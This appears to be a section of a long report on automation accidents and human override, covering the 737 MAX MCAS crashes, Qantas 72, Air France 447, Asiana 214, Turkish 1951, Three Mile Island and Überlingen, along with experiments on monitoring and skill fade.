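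KNKT estimated one sensor failure per million flight hours on the MAX, ten times the limit for a hazardous failure. The estimate is very rough because it rests on a single event in a young fleet. The longer record of all 737s includes 25 false or unexplained stick-shaker warnings in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours, which is close to the limit. The stronger objection to the design is that once the sensor failed, the safety case depended entirely on pilots responding quickly and correctly to a system Boeing had not told them about.

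### Why the off switch was not enough on Ethiopian 302

By March 2019, pilots knew MCAS existed. After the Lion Air crash, regulators worldwide had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for unwanted stabilizer movement, though without formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The crew of Ethiopian 302 used the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, but still lost control.

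*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. At 08:38:44 local time, just after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one peaked at 15.3. The captain's stick shaker started. He tried three times to engage the autopilot, which came on at the third attempt and stayed on for 32 seconds. MCAS stays off while the autopilot is on. By the time the autopilot disconnected itself, the flaps were almost up.

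| Local time | Event | Stabilizer (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 08:40:00 | First MCAS activation, 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 08:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 08:40:22 | Second activation, about 7 seconds | Moves nose-down |
| 08:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | Back to 2.3 |
| 08:40:38 | Crew use the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 08:40:43 | Third activation, with no effect | 2.3 |
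| 08:41:47 | First officer begins to try the hand wheel | 2.3 |
| 08:43:11 | Switches back on, two short nose-up trims | 2.3 |
| 08:43:21 | Fourth activation, about 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The third activation shows that the switches worked. But MCAS and the pilots used the same trim motor, so disconnecting it also took away the pilots' electric trim. The stabilizer stayed at 2.3 units, where the captain's last correction had left it. One uncorrected activation would have put it about that far down.

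The crew then had only the hand wheel, which turns the screw that moves the stabilizer. The wheel was hard to turn for two reasons. First, both pilots were pulling back on the column to keep the nose up, which raised the elevator. The air pressing on the elevator also loaded the stabilizer, so the screw had to turn against that load. Second, air loads increase with the square of speed. The aircraft was flying at more than 360 knots for much of this period, and the load at 360 knots is about twice the load at 250 (360² ÷ 250² ≈ 2.1). After nine seconds the first officer reported that the wheel was not working.

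Pilots can relieve the load by easing off the column for a moment and turning the wheel while the elevator is closer to neutral. But the nose drops while they do it, and this crew was already struggling to climb. They needed an average pull of 94 pounds to hold the aircraft roughly level. US rules allow 75 pounds for short periods with two hands, and 10 pounds for long periods. The force they needed is hard to reconcile with Boeing's assumption that the column alone could counter an activation, although the aircraft was flying above its maximum operating speed of 340 knots.

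The automation contributed to that speed. The engines had stayed near take-off power since departure. The automatic throttle would normally have received a new target during the climb, but the false sensor data had stopped the flight management computer from sending it valid commands. The only indication was a display that still showed "ARM" when it would usually have changed to "N1".

At about 08:42:50 the pilots reviewed their warnings, and the captain read out "Left Alpha Vane", another name for the left angle-of-attack sensor. This was the faulty part, but the cockpit had no control that would make MCAS use the other sensor. Shortly afterwards, with the control column still too heavy, the crew turned the trim motor back on, which was the only way to get electric trim but also restored MCAS. They trimmed up only briefly. MCAS activated five seconds later, and within about half a minute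 the aircraft had hit the ground.

The cutout switches gave pilots an all-or-nothing choice of the kind that Woods and Sarter had objected to, since they could either keep both electric trim and MCAS or turn both off. If the pilots had trimmed the stabilizer back to 4.6 units before using the switches, they would hardly have needed the manual trim wheel. At 0.2 units per second, that would have taken about 12 more seconds of trimming.

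### Could the Ethiopian crew have recovered?

The three national investigation agencies involved disagreed on this. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that EAIB attributed the crash to repeated MCAS commands, triggered by a single faulty sensor, which put the aircraft into an "unrecoverable" dive. The NTSB took part because Boeing had built the aircraft in the United States. It wrote, in comments quoted by Aviation Week, that proper crew management under existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". EAIB left these comments out of its final report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself. A week later France's agency, the BEA, also criticised the Ethiopian report. AviationPros described this as a rare split between agencies, and noted that the French and American critics did not dispute Boeing's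 part in the accident.

The NTSB also called EAIB's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash. It thought something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and said EAIB had left out the evidence for this.

EAIB's own timeline supports some of the criticism of the crew. The captain tried to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was active and the two sets of instruments disagreed. The crew raised the flaps, left the engines at high power, and turned the trim motor back on but did not trim for long enough. All this happened within six minutes, and the first officer had only 361 flying hours.

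But that first officer suggested the right switches within 40 seconds of the first activation, more than five times faster than the crew who had saved the Lion Air aircraft. Recovery was possible in the sense that a known sequence of actions would have worked. The first officer and captain had to trim first, then cut the motor, and keep the speed down throughout, while a false stall warning rattled the captain's column. "Unrecoverable" fits the last dive but not the minutes before it. Whether an ordinary crew would have managed the recovery is the more useful test of a design, and the NTSB's version doesn't show that one would have. Two of the three crews who met this fault did not recover.

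Until 08:40:38, the pilots of Ethiopian 302 could have overruled MCAS by using the trim switch for longer. After that, they knew what had happened and had stopped MCAS, but they had no usable way to move the stabilizer. By the working test, they lacked effective control unless they slowed down, eased the load on the wheel or took the risk of restoring power.

### A false reading with three sensors: Qantas 72

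Ten years before Lion Air 610, false angle-of-attack data caused an Airbus A330 to pitch down. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units, which supply the aircraft's speed, altitude and angle of attack, began to produce false spikes. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down two minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. A second pitch-down followed. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia about an hour after diverting, according to the ATSB.

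On the A330, a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's sidestick sends instructions to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers also enforce hard limits. Even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stalling point. This protects the aircraft from a frightened or disoriented pilot, and it lets a pilot who needs to climb urgently pull as hard as possible without judging where the stall begins. Pilots can remove the limits only by switching off some of the computers or data units.

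The limits depend on accurate data, and the computers on Qantas 72 compared readings from three units, two of which continued to work correctly. When a value jumped, the computers ignored it and used an earlier one for 1.2 seconds. If another spike arrived as that period ended, they could accept it as real. The ATSB found that the method worked very well in general but could not handle spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. The ATSB knew of no other pitch-down from this cause in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Airbus redesigned the method. Investigators never established what had triggered the spikes, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*.

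The Qantas 72 crew deserve credit for the landing, but they had advantages that the 737 MAX crews did not. Their false data came in short bursts, so each command ended by itself, while the sensors on the 737s read high until the planes crashed. Qantas 72 was also at about 37,000 feet, while Ethiopian 302 was about 1,500 feet above the airfield when its crew cut off the trim.

### The JetBlue pitch-down of October 2025

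On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying on autopilot from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without any instruction from the pilots. The aircraft pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The crew diverted to Tampa.

The evidence suggests that the fault was in a computer, not a sensor. The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn instructions from the sidestick or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, JetBlue told the FAA that flight data showed the second ELAC was the cause, and the airline replaced the unit. The BEA's preliminary notice adds that the aircraft probably dropped as control passed from one ELAC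 to the other, a handover meant to keep a failure from having any noticeable effect.

Airbus named the ELAC as a possible factor, and regulators concluded that other aircraft could have the same problem, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data. An airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines, required them to modify aircraft with the affected ELACs and banned them from reinstalling those units or fitting them to aircraft without them.

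According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, the NTSB's preliminary report of 29 January 2026 put the loss of altitude at only about 100 feet, in smooth air, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries. Even a drop this small can throw people without seat belts into the ceiling. The autopilot recovered the aircraft without the pilots, who could hardly have done it faster.

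### Should the pilot have the last word?

Boeing has traditionally let pilots exceed an aircraft's normal limits by pulling hard enough, while Airbus builds in limits that the sidestick cannot cross. Although software repeatedly acted against the crews in the 737 MAX crashes, the crashes do not make a case for giving pilots final authority, because MAX pilots already had it. They could counter MCAS with opposite trim indefinitely, as the Lion Air captain did for five minutes, or switch it off. The Airbus crew had less power to override the computers, and everyone on board survived.

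Three accidents and an incident can't show which approach is safer overall, but they do show that an override is of little use unless the pilot can use it in the time available. No override would have been fast enough to prevent the first injuries to the Qantas and JetBlue passengers. Better checking of the data or a cleaner switch between computers would have helped. The MAX crews had minutes, so the form of the override mattered a great deal. They had to use it fully each time, it reset the system it was meant to defeat, and its final version disabled the tool they needed to undo what the system had done.

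A hard limit that depends on one sensor would be worse than MCAS, because pilots would have no trim switch to counter it. With three units and a good method of comparing them, the risk of a false command can fall low enough that protection against stalls is worth it. MCAS had the weakest part of each approach. It acted on one sensor, as if a pilot could always correct it, but it could move the stabilizer far enough to overpower the pilot. Boeing's redesigned version requires both sensors to agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and always lets a pilot override it with the column.

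## What happened when pilots lost track of the automation or had to take over suddenly?

The software on the 737 MAX moved the aircraft against its pilots' commands. In three earlier accidents, conventional automation had stopped doing a job that pilots normally left to it. The crews of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 and Asiana flight 214 relied on the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to hold a chosen speed, but it was not holding their speed and both aircraft slowed towards a stall. On Air France flight 447, the two copilots knew the autopilot had disconnected, but they had to fly the aircraft without understanding its situation.

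The first two accidents involved mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in. Pilots select many modes themselves, but Woods and Sarter also described indirect mode changes, in which the system switches modes because of its own logic, a sensor reading or a pilot's input meant for something else. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that mode confusion is common because autopilots have many modes and complicated conditions for moving between them. They class it as a coordination failure, since every component may be working as designed.

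### Turkish Airlines 1951: an altimeter that read minus eight feet

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 arriving from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010) attributes the accident to a false height reading and the crew's failure to notice its effects.

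The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The autothrottle used the left one, and the autopilot flying the approach used the right one. During the approach the left altimeter began to read −8 feet. The autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter if the left one had reported a fault, but it sent the reading as valid. The investigators never found out why the left altimeter failed.

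Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally enters a mode called "retard flare", which reduces thrust to idle. It does so below 27 feet if the wing flaps are extended far enough and some other conditions are met. The height reading of minus eight feet was below that limit and the flaps were out, so the autothrottle cut the thrust while the aircraft was still far above the runway. The pilots' displays showed the word "RETARD".

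The autopilot had the correct height and kept following the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway. Without thrust the aircraft slowed, and the autopilot could stay on the path only by raising the nose. Lift is proportional to the square of the speed and, up to the stall, increases with the angle of attack. At 126 knots, the speed term is (126 ÷ 144)², or about 77 per cent, of its value at the 144 knots the crew had selected, so the wing needs a larger angle of attack to produce the same lift. For a while, raising the nose kept the aircraft on the path and hid the loss of thrust, much as Bainbridge's controller hides a leak.

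| Height (feet) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | The crew check off the height with the landing checklist unfinished |
| 750 | The speed falls below the selected 144 knots |
| 500 | The crew call out the height and continue |
| 460 | The stick shaker warns of an approaching stall |
| About 350 | The thrust levers are fully forward, but the aircraft has already stalled |

In the roughly 24 seconds before the stick shaker activated, the pilots would have noticed the problem if they had paid closer attention to speed and pitch. When the speed reached 126 knots, the frame around the airspeed reading changed colour and began to flash. The artificial horizon also showed that the nose was too high.

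Several things drew the crew's attention elsewhere. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up 5.5 nautical miles from the runway, although its own procedures required at least 6.2 at that height. The aircraft therefore met the glide path from above and had to slow down and descend at the same time. A pilot would expect idle thrust in that situation, so the mode change looked normal. The late line-up also delayed the landing checklist. Because visibility was poor, the airline's rules required the crew to abandon the approach if they had not finished preparing by 1,000 feet.

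It was also a training flight. The captain was instructing a first officer who had come from the air force and was flying to Schiphol for the first time. A third pilot was there to catch what the other two missed. He pointed out the altimeter fault but didn't warn about the speed until after the stick shaker had started. Shortly before that, he had been passing messages between the captain and the cabin crew.

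The aircraft could still have recovered when the stick shaker started. The first officer responded correctly, immediately pushing the control column and thrust levers forward. Then the captain took over, which probably interrupted him. The autothrottle, which neither pilot had disconnected, was still in its landing mode and pulled the levers back to idle. The captain then disconnected it but did not add thrust at once. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full thrust.

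### A warning that earlier crews had noticed

The Dutch Safety Board found that the crew could not have known that the autothrottle was using the false reading. Their manuals had no in-flight procedure for a faulty radio altimeter, and their training did not cover which systems depended on it. European rules required pilots to practice recovering from an approaching stall only when they qualified on a new aircraft type. The first officer had done this recently, which may explain his quick reaction, but the captain had not done it for many years.

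In 2004, Boeing's safety review board discussed two incidents in which a negative radio altimeter reading had put the autothrottle into landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After simulator tests and a statistical analysis, the company concluded that pilots would have enough warning to step in. That year it told airlines not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter was already broken before departure, but it gave no equivalent instruction for a failure in flight. Boeing later argued that crews can use a checklist only for a fault they can readily identify, and that this fault produced no alert.

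Boeing's confidence in pilots had some basis. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, the same thing had happened on this aircraft twice in the previous 48 hours, and both crews noticed the RETARD display and the falling speed, disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely. But those crews did not have the distractions of flight 1951. They also did not report the incidents, because the fault could not be reproduced on the ground and did not return on the flight home. Turkish Airlines received 550 safety reports from its cockpit crews in 2008, and none mentioned radio altimeters. Because crews recovered without reporting the fault, there was less evidence on record that the design needed to change.

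The Dutch Safety Board concluded that Boeing could reasonably have recognised a safety risk and should have told pilots about it. According to Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash*, The New York Times reported that some experts had gone further in unpublished work, blaming risky design choices and faulty safety assessments. The published report supports part of this criticism. Boeing had assumed that pilots would notice the error, but a short line-up could help hide it, and more than half of the approaches to that runway used one.

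Van Paassen and colleagues cite the accident as an example of automated functions interfering with each other, and describe the automation on older designs such as the 737 as notoriously fragmented. The autothrottle was landing the aircraft while the autopilot was still flying it down the glide path. A person who saw both height readings and the view from the cockpit would have known which reading to ignore, but neither system compared them.

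### Asiana 214: the mode called HOLD

On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall just short of a runway at San Francisco, although the weather was clear and no sensor had failed. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 people were seriously injured.

The aircraft was too high as it neared the airport, so the pilot flying tried to descend faster by selecting flight level change, a mode that uses thrust and pitch to take the aircraft to a selected altitude. Less than a minute earlier, he had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. He had apparently forgotten this, NTSB investigator Bramble told the Flight Safety Foundation. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the automation began a climb.

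The pilot of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, this switches the autothrottle to HOLD. The thrust levers then stay where the pilot puts them and the autothrottle no longer controls speed, although the name suggests that something is being held steady. The display showed HOLD in green, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

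| Point in the approach | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|
| 1,500 feet, thrust at idle | 169 |
| 500 feet | 137, the selected approach speed |
| 90 feet, the supervising pilot calls "speed" | 110 |
| 86 feet, thrust levers move forward | 109 |
| Three seconds before impact | 103 |

The speeds at 1,500 and 86 feet come from *Automation exceptions and flight path management* by Cox, who was the NTSB's operational factors investigator for the accident. The "speed" call comes from the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from its public meeting, and the last speed comes from a report by the aviation news outlet AIN (2014).

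The Asiana aircraft's thrust stayed at idle for 70 seconds. By Cox's account, 28 seconds passed between the speed falling below 137 knots and someone adding thrust, and the aircraft lost 28 knots in that time. At 500 feet its height and speed had looked almost perfect, but it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700, and the engines were idling. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon the approach, though Cox thought they would have landed safely if they had just restored normal approach thrust at that point.

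The crew noticed at about 200 feet that the aircraft was low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until it was below 100 feet, when it could no longer do so. The stick shaker started about four seconds before impact.

Two other protections might have saved them. The 777's autothrottle has a "wake-up" feature that switches it on if the speed stays too low for a second, but this does not work in HOLD. The crew also nearly restored speed control by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, whose bars show where to point the aircraft. If both flight directors are off while the autopilot is off, the autothrottle returns to its speed mode, and here it would have maintained 137 knots. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both off on a visual approach and then turning one back on. On this flight the crew changed the two switches in an order that never left both off at once.

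### Was HOLD a bad design or a badly taught one?

On older aircraft, pilots had to disconnect the autothrottle to adjust thrust for a moment. Boeing created HOLD so that 777 pilots could just move the levers and the autothrottle would stop controlling thrust. This made it easier for pilots to take control, but they could also do so without intending to.

Many of the Boeing 777 pilots investigators interviewed did not know that the autothrottle could become dormant in this way. Boeing's manual was unclear about it, and Asiana's training slides left it out. The simulator exercise that demonstrated the wake-up feature did not show when it would not work. One Asiana instructor had encountered the problem several times in flight and taught it to his students, including the pilot flying that day, but his warning never reached Boeing or the company's manuals.

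Asiana criticised the autothrottle's design, while Boeing pointed to the pilots' actions and departures from procedure, AIN reported. The NTSB's statement of probable cause cited the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of speed and the delay in abandoning the landing. The NTSB listed the system's complexity and its inadequate description in manuals and training as contributing factors. It recommended simpler designs as well as better training, because the pilot had misunderstood how the modes worked and so had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control.

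The pilots' misunderstanding led them to think the speed was under control, but it does not fully explain why nobody looked. The runway was in view, and the lights beside it changed to show that the aircraft was too low. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Outside a simulator, the pilot flying had never before made a visual approach to a runway without electronic vertical guidance, and he was anxious about this one. The captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor.

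Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought more manual flying would probably have helped the pilot notice that the speed was falling. He did not trim the aircraft below 170 knots, so he would have had to pull harder on the control column as the aircraft slowed. He had flown for years with automation that made such cues unnecessary. Bramble argued that the mental skills for flying an approach can fade in the same way, because precise guidance spares pilots from using them.

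The accident also fits what Woods and Sarter call a "going sour" sequence, in which people and automation turn a minor problem into a dangerous one through a series of small misjudgements. Being too high at five miles is routine. The pilots could have recovered from each of the next steps, and could still have recovered from the last one at 500 feet.

### Air France 447: when the autopilot gave up control

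Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took nearly two years to find the wreckage and the flight recorders. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight's last minutes almost second by second.

The captain had gone to rest at about 02:02 UTC, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The less experienced one, in the right-hand seat, was at the controls. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, in cloud and light turbulence, and the autopilot was on.

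Aircraft measure speed with pitot tubes, which face the oncoming air. A computer subtracts the pressure of the surrounding air from the pressure in the tube and calculates the speed from the difference. If ice blocks the tube, the measured pressure falls even though the aircraft has not slowed. The left-hand speed display on flight 447 fell from about 275 knots to 60. At moderate speeds, the calculated speed is roughly proportional to the square root of the pressure difference, so the measured difference had fallen to about (60 ÷ 275)², or 5 per cent, of its earlier value.

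The computers could not determine which speed was right, so, as designed, they disconnected the autopilot and the autothrust, the Airbus equivalent of the autothrottle. They also switched from "normal law", which enforces the A330's hard limit on the angle of attack, to "alternate law", which gives the pilot only a stall warning. There was a good reason for this switch, since Qantas 72 had shown eight months earlier how dangerous protection based on false data could be. But the pilots lost the autopilot and the stall protection at the same moment.

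| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the copilot on the right takes the controls |
| 02:10:16 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is valid again, at 223 knots |
| 02:10:51 | A continuous stall warning starts |
| About 02:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots |
| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops soon after |
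| About 02:12:17 | The pilot pushes the nose down, and the warning starts again |
| 02:14:28 | The recordings end |

At first, the copilot corrected a roll by moving the sidestick almost from one limit to the other, and he raised the nose to 11 degrees in about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost about 50 knots. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The copilot lowered the nose somewhat, and by 02:10:49 the roll was under control and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees.

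Two seconds later the stall warning sounded. The copilot selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16 degrees, then began to fall. When the captain came back, the aircraft was passing 35,000 feet and losing about 10,000 feet per minute, with its nose still pointing up and its angle of attack above 40 degrees.

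### A warning that stopped as the stall got worse

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped when the measured speeds became so low that the computers treated them as invalid, although the aircraft was more deeply stalled than before. When the copilot finally pushed the nose down, which was the right response, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned, as if he were causing the stall. The recordings cannot show how much this influenced him, but the crew could no longer use the warning to judge whether their actions were working.

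AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned the stall warning or a stall. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack, the measurement that would have shown the problem most clearly. The flight directors may also have displayed a misleading instruction. The copilots had left them on, and their guidance bars disappeared when the autopilot disconnected. The recorder did not store what the bars showed afterwards, so investigators had to reconstruct it. One reading, given in the title of AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012), would help explain why the copilot kept pulling, but it remains an inference from reconstructed data.

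According to FlightGlobal, the BEA attributed the copilot's excessive first inputs to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of training in the delicate handling that high altitude requires. Both copilots had practised dealing with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but neither connected that exercise with what was happening. The other copilot began reading out the messages on the aircraft's warning screen, in no clear order. Woods and Sarter had described this difficulty as an escalation principle. The more trouble a system is in, the more information its operators must process, so a demanding interface burdens them most when they have the least attention to spare.

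The BEA found that the pilots failed to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, corrected the flight path too late and too little, and never diagnosed the stall. But many of its recommendations concerned training, cockpit displays and how airlines and regulators learn from earlier incidents. Air France and Airbus later faced prosecution.

### Two kinds of lost control

The crews of flights 1951 and 214 did not know that the autothrottle had stopped holding their speed, so they failed the part of the working test about knowing who held control authority. They had enough time to act, and their displays showed the speed. Before the stick shaker activated, even a pilot who knew nothing about RETARD or HOLD could have saved the aircraft by checking the speed and pushing the thrust levers forward. The crew of flight 1951 also had to stop the autothrottle from pulling the levers back, so not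 knowing its mode made their recovery harder.

The crew of flight 447 knew who was flying. Within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, the copilot announced that he had the controls, and his colleague soon read out the change to alternate law. But they lacked information in a form they could use. The left-hand speed reading was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three readings agreed again about a minute after the disconnection. However, the crew had no indication that they could now trust the readings, and a pilot cannot tell from a correct speed alone that the wing has stalled.

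A clearer display of modes, or a spoken warning of low speed, would address the problem on flights 1951 and 214. The 777 already had a low-speed alert, but the NTSB found that its designers had tailored it to cruising flight, when an aircraft has more height to recover. Neither measure would have done much to help the crew of flight 447, who already had a loud and accurate warning for most of a minute. They needed a quick way to understand the aircraft's condition and practice flying it by hand at high altitude.

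### What experiments show about monitoring and takeover

Accidents show that attentive professionals can miss a falling speed, but not how much the automation contributed. Experiments can measure this by varying only the automation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people watched an automated system for failures while doing two other tasks by hand. Participants missed more failures when the automation had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. They detected failures well when monitoring was their only task. This matches flight 1951, where three pilots were occupied with a checklist, instruction and messages from the cabin, although the participants were not airline pilots.

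The broadest evidence comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked automation by degree, which rises as machines take over later stages of a task and more of each stage. For the water tank, a low degree of automation would display the level. Higher degrees would predict an overflow, then recommend stopping the pump, and the highest would stop it.

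Onnasch and colleagues found that with a higher degree of automation, people and machines together performed better in routine operation and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These harms seemed most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. Because the researchers summarised the effects by statistical significance, their results are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size. The results support a trade-off, but a designer can't use them to predict how many seconds of delay or how many missed failures to expect.

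In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this prediction with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Professional operators have training, procedures and colleagues that participants in a simple laboratory task lack, so the result is a serious challenge to how widely the prediction applies. Studies with professionals are usually small, though, and can miss a real effect. The safest conclusion is that automation's effect on how well people take over depends on what else they have to do and how well they have prepared.

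Pilots' skills also fade unevenly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even though they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who stayed engaged while supervising the automation seemed to keep these mental skills better. The sample was small, but the result agrees with Bramble's view of Asiana 214 and with the confusion on Air France 447.

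Pilots may fail at a practised skill when they need it unexpectedly. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman and colleagues (2017) had airline pilots practise recovering from a stall in a simulator, then tested them on both expected and unexpected stalls. The pilots followed the procedure less well when surprised. A simulator check in which the pilot knows a stall is coming can therefore overstate how well the same pilot would handle an unexpected one in cruise with the autopilot on.

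## When did human intervention help, and when did it make things worse?

The 737 MAX crews needed a better way to overrule their aircraft, and the gas controller in Columbus needed a valve to close. But giving supervisors more power to override automation doesn't always help, because people have also overridden automation that was right. They did so at a nuclear plant in 1979, in the air over southern Germany in 2002 and in a pipeline control room in 2010. The automation in all three cases was conventional.

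### Three Mile Island: turning down the emergency cooling

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds but still needed cooling, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. This decay heat takes about an hour to fall to 1 per cent of the reactor's normal output, according to KSU (2007), a training company owned by Sweden's nuclear operators.

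Pressure in the cooling circuit had briefly risen, and a relief valve had opened to lower it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and the reactor began to lose water. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open.

About two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps responded correctly by starting automatically and forcing in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank on the cooling circuit that normally holds water under a cushion of steam. That level was rising even though the reactor was losing water. The stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer, so the escaping steam drew water up into the tank.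 The falling pressure also let water elsewhere in the circuit boil, and the steam this produced pushed still more water into the tank.

The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion the pressure becomes hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, the operators shut one off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. They should have recognized from the falling pressure and the hot pipe behind the relief valve that the reactor was losing water, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so a hot pipe seemed normal. At 6:22 a newly arrived supervisor had a backup valve closed, which stopped the leak. About half the core melted, although KSU describes the health effects of the radioactive releases as negligible.

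The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been a fairly insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had made the same mistake in September 1977. It did no serious harm there because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, then urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

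### Überlingen: two instructions that were each safe alone

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The two units normally coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots have to carry out the instructions themselves.

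The times below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the report of Germany's air accident investigators.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend" | TCAS: "climb", as the pilot pushes the nose down |
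| 21:34:59 | The crew have begun to descend | The copilot points out the instruction to climb |
| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Both aircraft had been at about 36,000 feet, and each lost about 1,100 feet in the last 36 seconds. If either had stayed level, the other would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The BFU concluded that the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. According to *Überlingen*, on the aviation blog MiGFlug, the BFU also found that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

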